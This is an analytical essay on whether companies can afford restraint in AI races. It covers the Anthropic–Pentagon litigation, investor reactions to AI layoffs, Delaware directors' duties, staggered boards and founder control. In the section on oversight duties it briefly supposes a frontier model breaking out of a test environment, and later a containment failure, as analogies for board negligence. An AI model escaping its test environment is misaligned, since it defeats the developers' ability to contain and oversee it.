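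Because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. On August 28, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

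On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

In the race models, rivals and customers penalize a company that holds back, but the models leave out governments, which can also punish a supplier. Neither a charter nor a founder's voting majority protects a company from government punishment. Anthropic's refusal also did not keep AI out of the military. Hours after Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

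### Whether caution wins customers

There is some evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic with the public. Within days, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. It is hard to know how much that was worth, since people who download a free app out of sympathy may never pay for it.

Investors were not put off for long, if at all. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock, particularly if the Pentagon dispute drew attention to that status. The record share sale went ahead while the litigation was still unresolved. Investors may still have discounted the stock, because a company growing this fast can lose billions in sales and still attract plenty of buyers for its shares.

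When Anthropic filed confidentially, Axios placed it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but credited this largely to an early focus on business customers. Those customers may have chosen Claude partly because they trusted it, as Tsoy's model of paying for safety would predict, but they may also have chosen it because it was good at writing code. Anthropic's position therefore doesn't show that caution put it ahead. A fair test would need two developers with equally capable models and different safety policies, and there has been no such pair.

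### Apple's late assistant

Apple is often cited as a company that moved slowly on AI and did not suffer for it. In June 2024 it announced a more personal version of its assistant, Siri, but in March 2025 it postponed the release because the software was not reliable enough. Investors complained that Apple was missing the AI boom, and some sued, alleging that it had misled them about how soon the features would be ready. Its shares fell about 18% in the first half of 2025, though fears about tariffs also contributed. By October the company was worth more than $4 trillion for the first time, and it still had not released the new Siri. In January 2026 Apple agreed to build it on Google's Gemini models.

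Investors' displeasure with Apple was therefore temporary, mostly because people kept buying iPhones. Frontier developers like OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable product to sell while a model is late, so Apple's recovery is weak evidence of what would happen to them.

Apple also wasn't clearly showing restraint. It had advertised the features and would presumably have shipped them had they worked. It did choose not to release an unreliable version, but that protected its brand as much as the public. One test of restraint is whether a company kept back something it could have sold. Anthropic did with Mythos, and Google probably did with LaMDA, whereas Apple mostly had nothing ready. The public often cannot tell whether a company had something it could sell, and a company that has fallen behind has an incentive to describe its slowness as care. Counting such companies as cautious exaggerates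 how many customers restraint loses, because they would have lost customers whatever their intentions.

### Block and the market's verdict on AI layoffs

Ordinary firms rarely announce a decision to keep their staff, so researchers have no date on which to measure investors' reaction. They have instead studied whether share prices rise when companies cut jobs and give AI as the reason.

A striking case is Block, the payments company behind Cash App and Square. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut nearly half the workforce, about 4,000 people according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). He did so although Block's profit was growing and it was returning more cash to shareholders, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The shares rose by more than 20% in after-hours trading, and the wider market fell the next morning.

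That might alarm a board considering whether to keep its staff, but Block published its annual results at the same time as it announced the layoffs, and investors were then selling software companies that they thought AI would replace. Earlier that month, shares in AppLovin, an advertising software firm, had fallen 19.7% in a day even though it reported better profits than analysts expected (*US stocks drop sharply as investors hunt for losers*, Marshall Independent, 2026). Investors sold AppLovin because it was exposed to AI competition, not because it had refused to automate. Dorsey's announcement may have persuaded them that Block would gain from AI rather than lose to it.

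Larger samples show much less dramatic results. Clifford's *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (2025) reports how Goldman Sachs analysts linked recent layoff announcements to share prices. The business researcher Mark Ma described his team's longer study in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) summarises CNBC's tracking of a smaller group of companies.

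| Study | Sample | Window | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs, in Clifford | Listed companies announcing layoffs in 2025, most of them citing benign reasons such as automation | Not stated | Shares fell 2% on average, and further where companies cited restructuring |
| Ma's team, in Fortune | Hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years | Not stated | Average return on layoff news close to zero; negative or close to zero in more than half of cases |
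| CNBC, in Market Briefs | 23 large companies that linked layoffs to AI | From each announcement to May 15, 2026 | 13 were lower, by about 25% on average |

The CNBC tally is the weakest of these. If each share had an even chance of rising or falling, at least 13 of 23 would fall about a third of the time. The 25% figure also leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. Salesforce fell 32%, but investors had already been abandoning its sector for months for other reasons.

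Goldman's result is more informative, but it may reflect the companies themselves more than automation. Those announcing layoffs had faster growth in debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits, than others in their industries. Investors may have concluded that a company blaming AI for its job cuts was really short of money. They had much less reason to suspect this of Block, which had healthy profits.

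Ma's explanation is that layoffs frighten the employees whose cooperation companies need to use the technology. His team examined millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and found that comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Companies whose staff felt better about AI were also more productive. This is a correlation, and staff at successful companies may feel better about everything.

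On average, a chief executive who keeps the staff does not seem to be giving up an easy rise in the share price. A share-price reaction near zero would still fit the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, because investors might expect every competitor to copy a layoff, leaving nobody with an advantage. Daniel Keum, a management professor at Columbia Business School, makes this point about competitors in Market Briefs. A reaction near zero would equally fit an AI programme that saves no money. Competitors' share prices on the same day would help distinguish the two explanations, since one firm's automation should hurt its rivals.

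### Rewards for adopting and launching AI

Evidence on adoption gives firms a little more reason to wait. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) used companies' annual filings from 2016 to 2025 to distinguish real use of AI from hype. By 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their business processes, and another 10% were using it to produce goods or services. Profitability dipped as firms began to adopt AI and recovered as they went further, a pattern known as a "J-curve", but productivity did not differ. A company that waited until 2025 therefore avoided the dip without falling measurably behind in productivity. But two thirds of the deep adopters were technology firms, so the result may not apply to an insurer.

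Investors reward a connection to AI more clearly than they reward layoffs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that tend to move with AI stocks earned higher returns than shares that do not. The advantage was larger around model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though much of it built up gradually between releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at three-day windows around AI news in early 2026. After one event in February, shares fell most among service vendors whose revenue AI threatened most directly. In both studies investors were judging which companies AI would help or hurt, and a company that automates quickly can still be badly exposed.

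### Companies that hired people back

Some companies have found that they automated too soon. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used an AI chatbot to cut customer service costs but began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Bussewitz (2026) describes both cases in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* and adds that nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies, about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. A company can regret the decision without reversing it, so the combined figure probably overstates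 how many changed course.

The number of reversals is hard to establish because companies announce job cuts to investors and reverse them quietly. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, which makes the retreat embarrassing. She also said that former employees who consider returning ask for more money. A firm that waits avoids this expense and keeps people who know how to do undocumented work.

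Waiting is most valuable when a company doesn't yet know whether the AI can do the job. Klarna's experience was a good reason for an insurer to keep its claims handlers in 2025, but a weaker one once the insurer can test a much better system on last year's claims.

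## What the law lets directors sacrifice for the long term

The law lets directors choose restraint in nearly every decision that an AI developer or an insurer is likely to face. People who doubt that companies can hold back sometimes argue that the law forbids it, because directors must maximise profit and restraint lowers profit. Their argument contains some truth, and a board that overlooks that truth can lose in court.

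Delaware law matters most here because most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are. The state's Court of Chancery decides company disputes without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

### What is wrong with the argument

Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a suit against the directors of Meta, concluded that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. This is a form of shareholder primacy, the view that directors must ultimately serve shareholders' financial interests, but it does not oblige them to maximise this year's profit. Laster reasoned that because a company has no fixed end date and normally keeps the capital that shareholders put in, directors should manage that capital as a permanent investment. Directors may spend money on staff, customers or the public if they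 expect the company to benefit eventually.

The claim that restraint lowers profit is a forecast. In most of the race models, a firm that holds back alone loses money, but a real board has much less information for predicting the outcome. Nobody knows, for example, whether selling Mythos widely would have made Anthropic's shares worth more.

Even if both claims were true of a particular delay, a court would probably not intervene. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a judge applies when somebody sues. The test is usually much more lenient than the duty. Directors can make a decision that most experts would have advised against, and that turns out badly for shareholders, without being liable.

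### The business judgment rule, step by step

The usual test is the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that an informed, good-faith decision by unconflicted directors stands. Suppose a shareholder sues over the six-month delay of a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The court would work through roughly these questions:

1. **Did the board decide anything?** Choosing to wait counts as a decision. Never discussing the matter does not.
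2. **Did most of the directors have a conflict of interest?** A director with a large stake in a rival that gains from the delay would have one.
3. **Did they inform themselves?** The shareholder must show gross negligence. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found it at Trans Union, a railcar leasing company whose directors had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement.
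4. **Did they act in good faith?** They must have honestly believed that they were serving the company, and they must not have knowingly broken the law.
5. **Could the decision have any rational business purpose?** The judge does not ask whether it was the best choice, or even a good one.

A shareholder who proves a conflict of interest or bad faith can force the directors to show that the decision was entirely fair to the company. Directors rarely have to pay damages for carelessness alone, because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

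The business judgment rule gives a board that reads and debates its safety team's report, then launches anyway, exactly the same protection as one that waits. The rule therefore allows directors to delay a launch but gives them no incentive to do so. If anything, its treatment of conflicts of interest slightly favours speed. Delaware judges regard a director's own shares as a reason to trust the director, so someone whose fortune depends on an early launch normally has no conflict in voting for one.

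### Ford, the Cubs and Time

People who think directors must maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company was extremely profitable. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and he spoke of creating jobs and spreading the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court told Ford that directors' discretion "does not extend to a change in the end itself", the end being shareholders' profit, and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But even here it left the business strategy alone and let him build the plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

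*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois case from 1968, more closely resembles a deployment race. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install floodlights, though every other major-league team played at night. A minority shareholder sued, claiming that this was losing the club money and that Wrigley considered baseball a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case. It suggested that a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually hurt the club, and held that failing to "follow the crowd" was not a breach of duty. A board that declines to match its rivals' release dates or layoffs could make the same defence, though the case does not bind Delaware judges.

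The leading Delaware case on whether directors may favor the long term is the state Supreme Court's *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc.* (1989). Time, the magazine publisher, had agreed to merge with Warner when Paramount offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash, and later $200. Time's directors refused, and restructured the Warner deal so that Time's shareholders would not vote on it. The court let them go ahead. It accepted that even a cash offer for every share could threaten a company's plans for reasons other than a low price. In a passage that Laster quotes, it said directors should generally chart the company's course "without regard to a fixed investment horizon". A board that may turn down a cash premium of that size can presumably also give up six months of sales.

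### Where latitude runs out

The Delaware courts set one limit in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and eBay owned 28.4% of it. The two men feared that after their deaths a buyer would try to extract more money from the site, so they adopted a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to buy more than a set number of shares.

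The judge struck it down. He said he admired their wish to serve communities, but could not accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize" the value of a for-profit company with other shareholders. He also said that under the business judgment rule, courts would not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular corporate culture might eventually help shareholders.

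The ruling is narrower than it sounds because it concerned a poison pill, which is a takeover defence. The judge therefore applied a tougher test, under which the directors had to prove that their action was reasonable. He did not order craigslist to start charging for its advertisements. A court reviewing a product's launch date would instead start from a presumption in the directors' favour.

Directors also have less latitude when they sell control of the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's directors had accepted that it would be sold, and they preferred one bidder partly because it promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the company was for sale, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. They could no longer argue that treating noteholders well would help the company in the long run, because the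 shareholders were being bought out and would not share in any later gains.

Suppose a rival offers $50 billion in cash for a developer and plans to release the developer's unfinished model at once. Another bidder offers $45 billion and promises to wait for better safeguards. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can refuse both offers, but if they decide to sell for cash, they cannot take the lower bid for the public's sake. This rule is a serious weakness in a race, because a developer that has fallen behind through caution is more likely than most to end up for sale.

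### Three reasons for the same delay

The board's reason for waiting can matter more than the delay itself. Suppose the directors of an ordinary Delaware company worth $1 trillion expect a six-month delay to cost it $2 billion. These figures are invented, but a board would need similar estimates.

**Liability and reputation.** The directors believe that launching now carries a 5% chance of a cyberattack that would cost the company $60 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $2.4 billion, so they vote to wait. Because this is an ordinary decision about risk, a shareholder's suit would almost certainly fail at an early stage. It would fail even if the estimate later looked foolish, provided the directors had taken reasonable care over it.

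**Long-term value.** This time the directors have no estimate of the losses from an attack. They think hospitals and banks will pay more, for years, to a developer with a record of careful releases. No one can check this, and the analysts who follow the company think it is wrong. The directors would still very probably win. *Time* supports their choice of a long time horizon, and the judge would look only for a rational link between the delay and the company's value. Their decision would be at risk only if there were no sign that they had discussed that link.

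**Humanity's interest, at shareholders' expense.** In this case, the directors believe that waiting would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and much else by 0.1 percentage points. To shareholders, that reduction is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is half the cost of the delay. The minutes record that shareholders will lose money the company will never make back, and that the board is waiting anyway because of the danger to everyone else.

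An ordinary company's directors would probably be in breach of their duty of loyalty, and the charter clause that excuses carelessness would not protect them. An article in *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1* points out that Henry Ford and the founders of craigslist openly admitted they were not trying to maximise shareholders' wealth. These directors would have made the same admission in writing. It is less clear what a court would do. The six months would be over by the time of a trial, and to win damages the shareholders would have to prove what an earlier launch would have earned. The more realistic threat is an expensive lawsuit and a settlement.

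If the same directors had put the reduction in risk at 0.3 percentage points, waiting would have been worth $3 billion to shareholders and the directors would have been legally safe. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to a fifth of a percentage point. A board that cares about humanity and also honestly expects the company to benefit is therefore legally safe, since directors may have more than one motive, but inventing the business reason is bad faith. A board that does so might well escape liability unless a shareholder's lawyer finds emails that contradict the minutes.

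The result also depends on the state. After *Revlon*, 32 other states passed "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider people other than shareholders, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025). Some of these statutes still require directors to act in shareholders' best interests, while others let boards decide whose interests come first. Under the second kind, directors who delayed a deployment for humanity's sake might well win in court. Delaware's nearest equivalent is the public benefit corporation.

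### When ignoring the danger is the breach

Directors can also breach their duties by failing to oversee the company. The Court of Chancery set out this duty of oversight in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and they must respond to the warnings it produces. Laster calls lawsuits over the first requirement "information-systems" claims and lawsuits over the second "red-flags" claims. Both are hard to win because the shareholder must show bad faith, not just poor supervision.

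Shareholders have had more success since the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and let the suit proceed.

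Two years later the Court of Chancery did the same in a suit against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million. Neither company's directors lost at trial, and the courts decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach.

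A frontier developer whose board had no regular way of hearing about dangerous test results would closely resemble Blue Bell. If its models had broken out of a test environment once and the directors knew but did nothing, it would resemble Boeing after the first crash. The oversight duty therefore gives directors a personal reason to build reporting systems and respond to what they learn. But it does not require a particular response, so a board that hears the safety team's warning, discusses it seriously and launches on schedule has probably complied.

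The duty works best against lawbreaking. Laster explains that Delaware law rejects "law as price", the idea that a company may break a rule whenever the profit exceeds the fine. Suppose launching a month early would bring in $100 million but break a safety law that carries a $10 million fine. Directors who knowingly choose the fine are disloyal to the company, even though they have made it $90 million richer. Each new safety statute therefore restrains directors more than its penalties alone would. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and shareholders could sue a Delaware board that knowingly ignored that requirement.

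Oversight claims are much harder to bring over lawful harm to outsiders. Shareholders normally bring these claims on the company's behalf, so the company must have suffered a loss. Courts are also reluctant to treat a bad commercial risk as bad faith. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the main oversight claims against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly missed the signs of the subprime mortgage crisis, because weighing business risk is the directors' job. An insurer's directors have not failed in their oversight if the company lawfully dismisses a thousand claims handlers, even if local shops lose business as a result. A developer whose model helps a stranger build a weapon is a harder case. A judge could call model safety mission critical, but food and aircraft safety were already heavily regulated when the oversight cases about them arose, which made it easier to identify what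 the directors had neglected.

### Can directors count harm to other companies?

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to extend directors' duties to cover harm that a company causes lawfully. Most of Meta's public shareholders are large institutions that own shares in thousands of companies. He argued that if Meta makes an extra dollar by damaging the rest of the economy, those shareholders may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on Meta. Because directors owe duties to shareholders, he reasoned, they should have to consider shareholders' whole portfolios. He added that Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because much of their wealth was in Meta.

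Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company, not in any other role. Earlier cases had already treated shareholders who were also employees or creditors this way. He also pointed to takeovers, where Delaware judges have always asked whether the price was fair to the shareholders of the company being sold. They ask this even though, for an investor who owns both companies, a higher price only moves money from one holding to the other.

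If one insurer in the five-insurer example holds back alone, it loses less than its four rivals gain in total, so an investor who owned all five equally would want it to hold back. Under *McRitchie*, its directors may not accept that loss to enrich the rivals' shareholders. They may still consider wider harm that would in turn hurt the company, and Laster expected a company that became a "pariah" to be hurt in this way.

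He took the problem of externalities seriously but thought Delaware's company law was the wrong tool for it. Diversified owners do not always want what the public wants, since they would also profit if competing companies quietly raised their prices together. And if Delaware imposed strong duties to outsiders, companies that disliked them would incorporate elsewhere.

Companies that want such duties can write them into their charters. Laster drafted sample clauses, one of which would limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. The Grunin Center warns that if a company can choose a broader purpose and does not, a court may read its directors' duties more narrowly.

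### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Laster's point about companies leaving Delaware looked prescient by March 2025, when lawyers were talking of a "DExit" and the state amended its company law in directors' favour through Senate Bill 21. The bill mainly concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have such deals approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested minority shareholders, or by both. Approval that meets the bill's conditions protects the directors and the controller from damages and from court orders undoing the deal.

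Shareholders challenged the bill in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it on February 27, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the safe harbours did not unconstitutionally strip the Court of Chancery of its powers, and that the legislature could apply the bill to claims that had arisen before it passed. In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues group the ruling with other recent decisions that protect Delaware's reputation among businesses.

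The bill changes little for a board that wants to delay releasing a model, because the business judgment rule already covered that decision. It matters more where a founder controls several companies. If a developer licensed an unreleased model to another of its founder's businesses, approval by a properly informed committee could now protect the deal from most challenges.

Senate Bill 21 may have a larger effect on oversight claims. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) says the bill limits "vexatious" demands for a company's books and records. The word "vexatious" reflects the perspective of a firm that defends companies. Shareholders use these demands to gather evidence before they sue, and they can now generally expect minutes and board papers but not emails. The Blue Bell case would probably survive these limits, since the shareholder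 relied on what the board's minutes left out. A shareholder who suspected that a developer's executives had privately discussed a containment failure would find it harder to build a case.

### Britain, and the duty to keep up

In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to matters including long-term consequences, employees' interests, the community and the environment, and the company's reputation. Lawyers call this "enlightened shareholder value".

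ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, tested the section in 2023. It sought permission to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf, arguing that their climate strategy was inadequate and would damage the company. The High Court refused. The judge said that directors had to balance many considerations, that courts were badly placed to do it for them, and that ClientEarth had not shown that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. He also suspected that the charity was pursuing its own policy aims rather than the interests of shareholders as a whole. Courts would probably respond the same way to an investor who tried to force a British company to slow down or speed up its use of AI.

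The list does little for employees whom a company replaces with AI. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that employees have almost no way to enforce directors' duties under British law or similar systems. If the company selects people for redundancy fairly, replacing them with software is not in itself unfair dismissal. The article argues that boards should still consult and retrain their workers, partly because a company that treats them badly may lose public goodwill. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the board.

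The article also describes the opposite worry, that a company which does not adopt AI will be left behind. Directors can still decide against adopting AI without breaching their duty to promote the company's success. The argument that they cannot, because AI is now necessary for success, has the same flaw as the claim that restraint is unlawful. An insurer's board that tests claims software, finds too many errors and decides to look again in a year has made a business judgment. *Shlensky* supports the board's right to make that judgment, and Klarna's experience of cutting its customer service too far supports its caution.

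Directors who never discussed AI would be at greater legal risk, because the business judgment rule does not protect neglect and British directors owe a separate duty of reasonable care. In Delaware, even directors who neglected AI would be hard to sue successfully if their company's charter excused carelessness. A company probably runs more legal risk by exaggerating its use of AI ("AI washing"). Apple's investors, for instance, sued over its promises about Siri, not over its slowness.

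### Whether law or markets bind harder

Markets constrain an ordinary decision to delay deployment more than the law does. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, accept that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. But they think that a mixture of legal and other norms still makes managers lean towards profit, and that developers with a stronger profit motive can raise more money and hire away engineers. A rival can take a cautious company's customers in a month, while a plaintiff suing its board would need good evidence and probably several years to win.

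The law constrains directors more when the company is being sold for cash, and when directors of an ordinary company openly put humanity ahead of shareholders. It may also influence directors beyond what the cases require, because a director who wrongly believes that the law demands the highest possible profit will act on that belief, and a cautious lawyer may not correct the mistake.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 comes close to testing the two constraints, although the directors did not dismiss Sam Altman over a release date. They ran a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity, and no shareholder could have sued them for neglecting profit. Few boards of major technology companies have had so much legal freedom to put safety first. That freedom did not help them when staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman soon lost their seats.

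## What directors stand to gain or lose: elections, share grants and founder votes

The OpenAI directors who lost their seats after removing Sam Altman had broken no law, and directors elsewhere can lose theirs over less drastic decisions. A board may be legally free to delay a model or keep its human claims handlers, but its directors have incomes and reputations to protect, and those interests mostly favour keeping up with rivals.

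### What waiting can cost a director

A director of a large insurer with widely spread shareholders might have to decide whether to keep a thousand claims handlers for another year. Directors of the biggest American companies earn a little over $300,000 a year for part-time work, more than half of it in shares. If this director has built up $2 million of the insurer's stock and the shares fall 5% because investors dislike the decision, the director loses $100,000 on paper. Losing the board seat would cost about three times that amount every year.

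Most directors stand unopposed and win easily, so their seats are normally safe. The danger comes from activist investors, often hedge funds, which buy a small stake, nominate their own candidates and ask the big fund managers for their votes. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the company. Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014), in *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, found that directors who faced contested elections in the United States between 1996 and 2010 also lost seats at other companies. They estimated that these directors typically lost $1.3 million to $2.9 million of income before retirement.

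Some activist investors campaign over long-term strategy rather than quicker profits, as Engine No. 1 did over Exxon's plans for a world that uses less oil. But a company that earns less than its rivals is an easier target for any campaign. A low share price also makes the company cheaper to buy, and a buyer usually replaces the board. A takeover is a real threat to the directors of a mid-sized insurer, but hardly one to Microsoft's, because almost nobody could afford to buy the company.

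Directors have a reputational reason to do what other boards do. If the insurer automates along with its competitors and it goes badly, its directors have made the same mistake as everybody else, which is easier to defend than waiting alone and losing customers. Fear of liability does little to offset this, since even in the Boeing case the directors' insurers paid the settlement, not the directors.

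Directors depend on management for information, so a chief executive who wants to launch a model can bring them a finished plan and a forecast of what a delay would cost. They may never see anyone else's estimate of the danger.

A founder may also have influence over directors through friendship or money. When Facebook (now Meta) considered issuing non-voting shares in 2016, Marc Andreessen sat on the committee that was meant to negotiate with Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the other shareholders. According to documents from a later lawsuit, Andreessen texted Zuckerberg advice during the committee's calls. Directors who are paid very well also have little reason to annoy the founder. In 2023, directors of Elon Musk's Tesla agreed to return $735 million to settle claims that they had overpaid themselves.

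### Staggered boards: patience or slack?

If fear of losing their seats makes directors hurry, safer seats might make them more patient. The usual way to protect seats is a staggered board, on which directors serve three-year terms and a third face election each year. Cremers and Sepe write in *The Shareholder Value of Empowered Boards* that supporters think this frees boards to invest for the long term, while critics think it lets managers get away with poor work. A challenger has to win two annual elections to gain a majority, and by then a six-month delay would be long over.

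Most of the research measures Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Early studies found that companies with staggered boards had lower values. Harvard Law School's Shareholder Rights Project then campaigned against such boards at more than 120 companies. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb criticized the project for relying on a "naked correlation" (*Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Long Term Investors' Duty to Revive the Staggered Board*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

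Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2013), in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, followed companies from 1978 to 2011 instead of comparing them at one moment. They found that a company's value tended to rise after it adopted a staggered board and fall after it gave one up. Companies with low values were also more likely to adopt staggered boards, which would explain why earlier studies linked these boards to lower value.

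The published version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017), made a narrower claim. It found no sign that staggered boards harm companies in general, and found a benefit at companies that innovate or depend heavily on relationships with employees, suppliers and others. Critics replied that companies change a great deal over several decades, and that after allowing for this, they found no statistically significant effect on firm value from adopting a staggered board.

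A 1990 Massachusetts law provided a better test because it imposed staggered boards on every company incorporated there, rather than letting companies choose. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* found that Tobin's Q rose at innovating companies, especially those under closer scrutiny from Wall Street. The gain seemed to come partly from more research, more capital spending and valuable patents. This is good evidence that insulating directors from shareholder pressure can make companies more patient, although it comes from one state and one law.

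Some evidence also suggests that managers work less hard when they are protected from takeovers. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studied factories whose parent companies became covered by state laws against hostile takeovers. Managers paid workers more and closed fewer old plants, but they also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Other scholars doubt that these laws protected managers much, because companies could already adopt poison pills.

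Scholars still disagree about staggered boards. *Do Staggered Boards Matter for Firm Value?* contrasts the law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who sees a persistent link between insulated boards and poor performance, with Cremers and Sepe, who want staggered boards to be nearly compulsory.

Neither side measured whether insulated boards held back a dangerous product, and their findings have different implications for the two AI races. Managerial slack might be welcome in the automation race, because managers who pay workers more and avoid closing plants are behaving much as an insurer would if it kept its claims handlers. The Massachusetts companies used their extra freedom to invest in research and equipment. That kind of patience could be harmful in the release race, since a frontier developer that did the same would build stronger models sooner.

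### Shares with extra votes

Holding a majority of the votes protects a founder better than any staggered board. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points.

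Extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. Three years is also a short period over which to test patience. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that when insiders' share of votes exceeded their share of ownership by a wider margin, chief executives earned more, acquisitions destroyed value more often, and capital spending added less to the company's value.

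Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026). He bears about 13 cents of every dollar the company loses, whether by delaying a model or by building too many data centres.

### How three sets of founders have used their freedom

Zuckerberg has mostly used his freedom to race. In October 2025 he told analysts that Meta would have to spend even more on AI the following year, and that "we want to make sure we're not underinvesting". The shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025), but Meta carried on. At a company without a controlling founder, a fall like that might have brought an activist investor to the next annual meeting.

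A year later, Meta's quarterly capital spending had risen from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion, and it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had fallen from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta also released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. Operating profit fell by 37%, largely because of a $10 billion legal settlement. Investors now seemed to support the strategy, and the shares rose more than 5% after the results.

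Even a founder who holds most of the votes cannot ignore the share price for ever. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022 while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. Nobody could remove him, yet he cut 11,000 jobs that November, probably in part because the employees he wanted to keep received some of their pay in shares.

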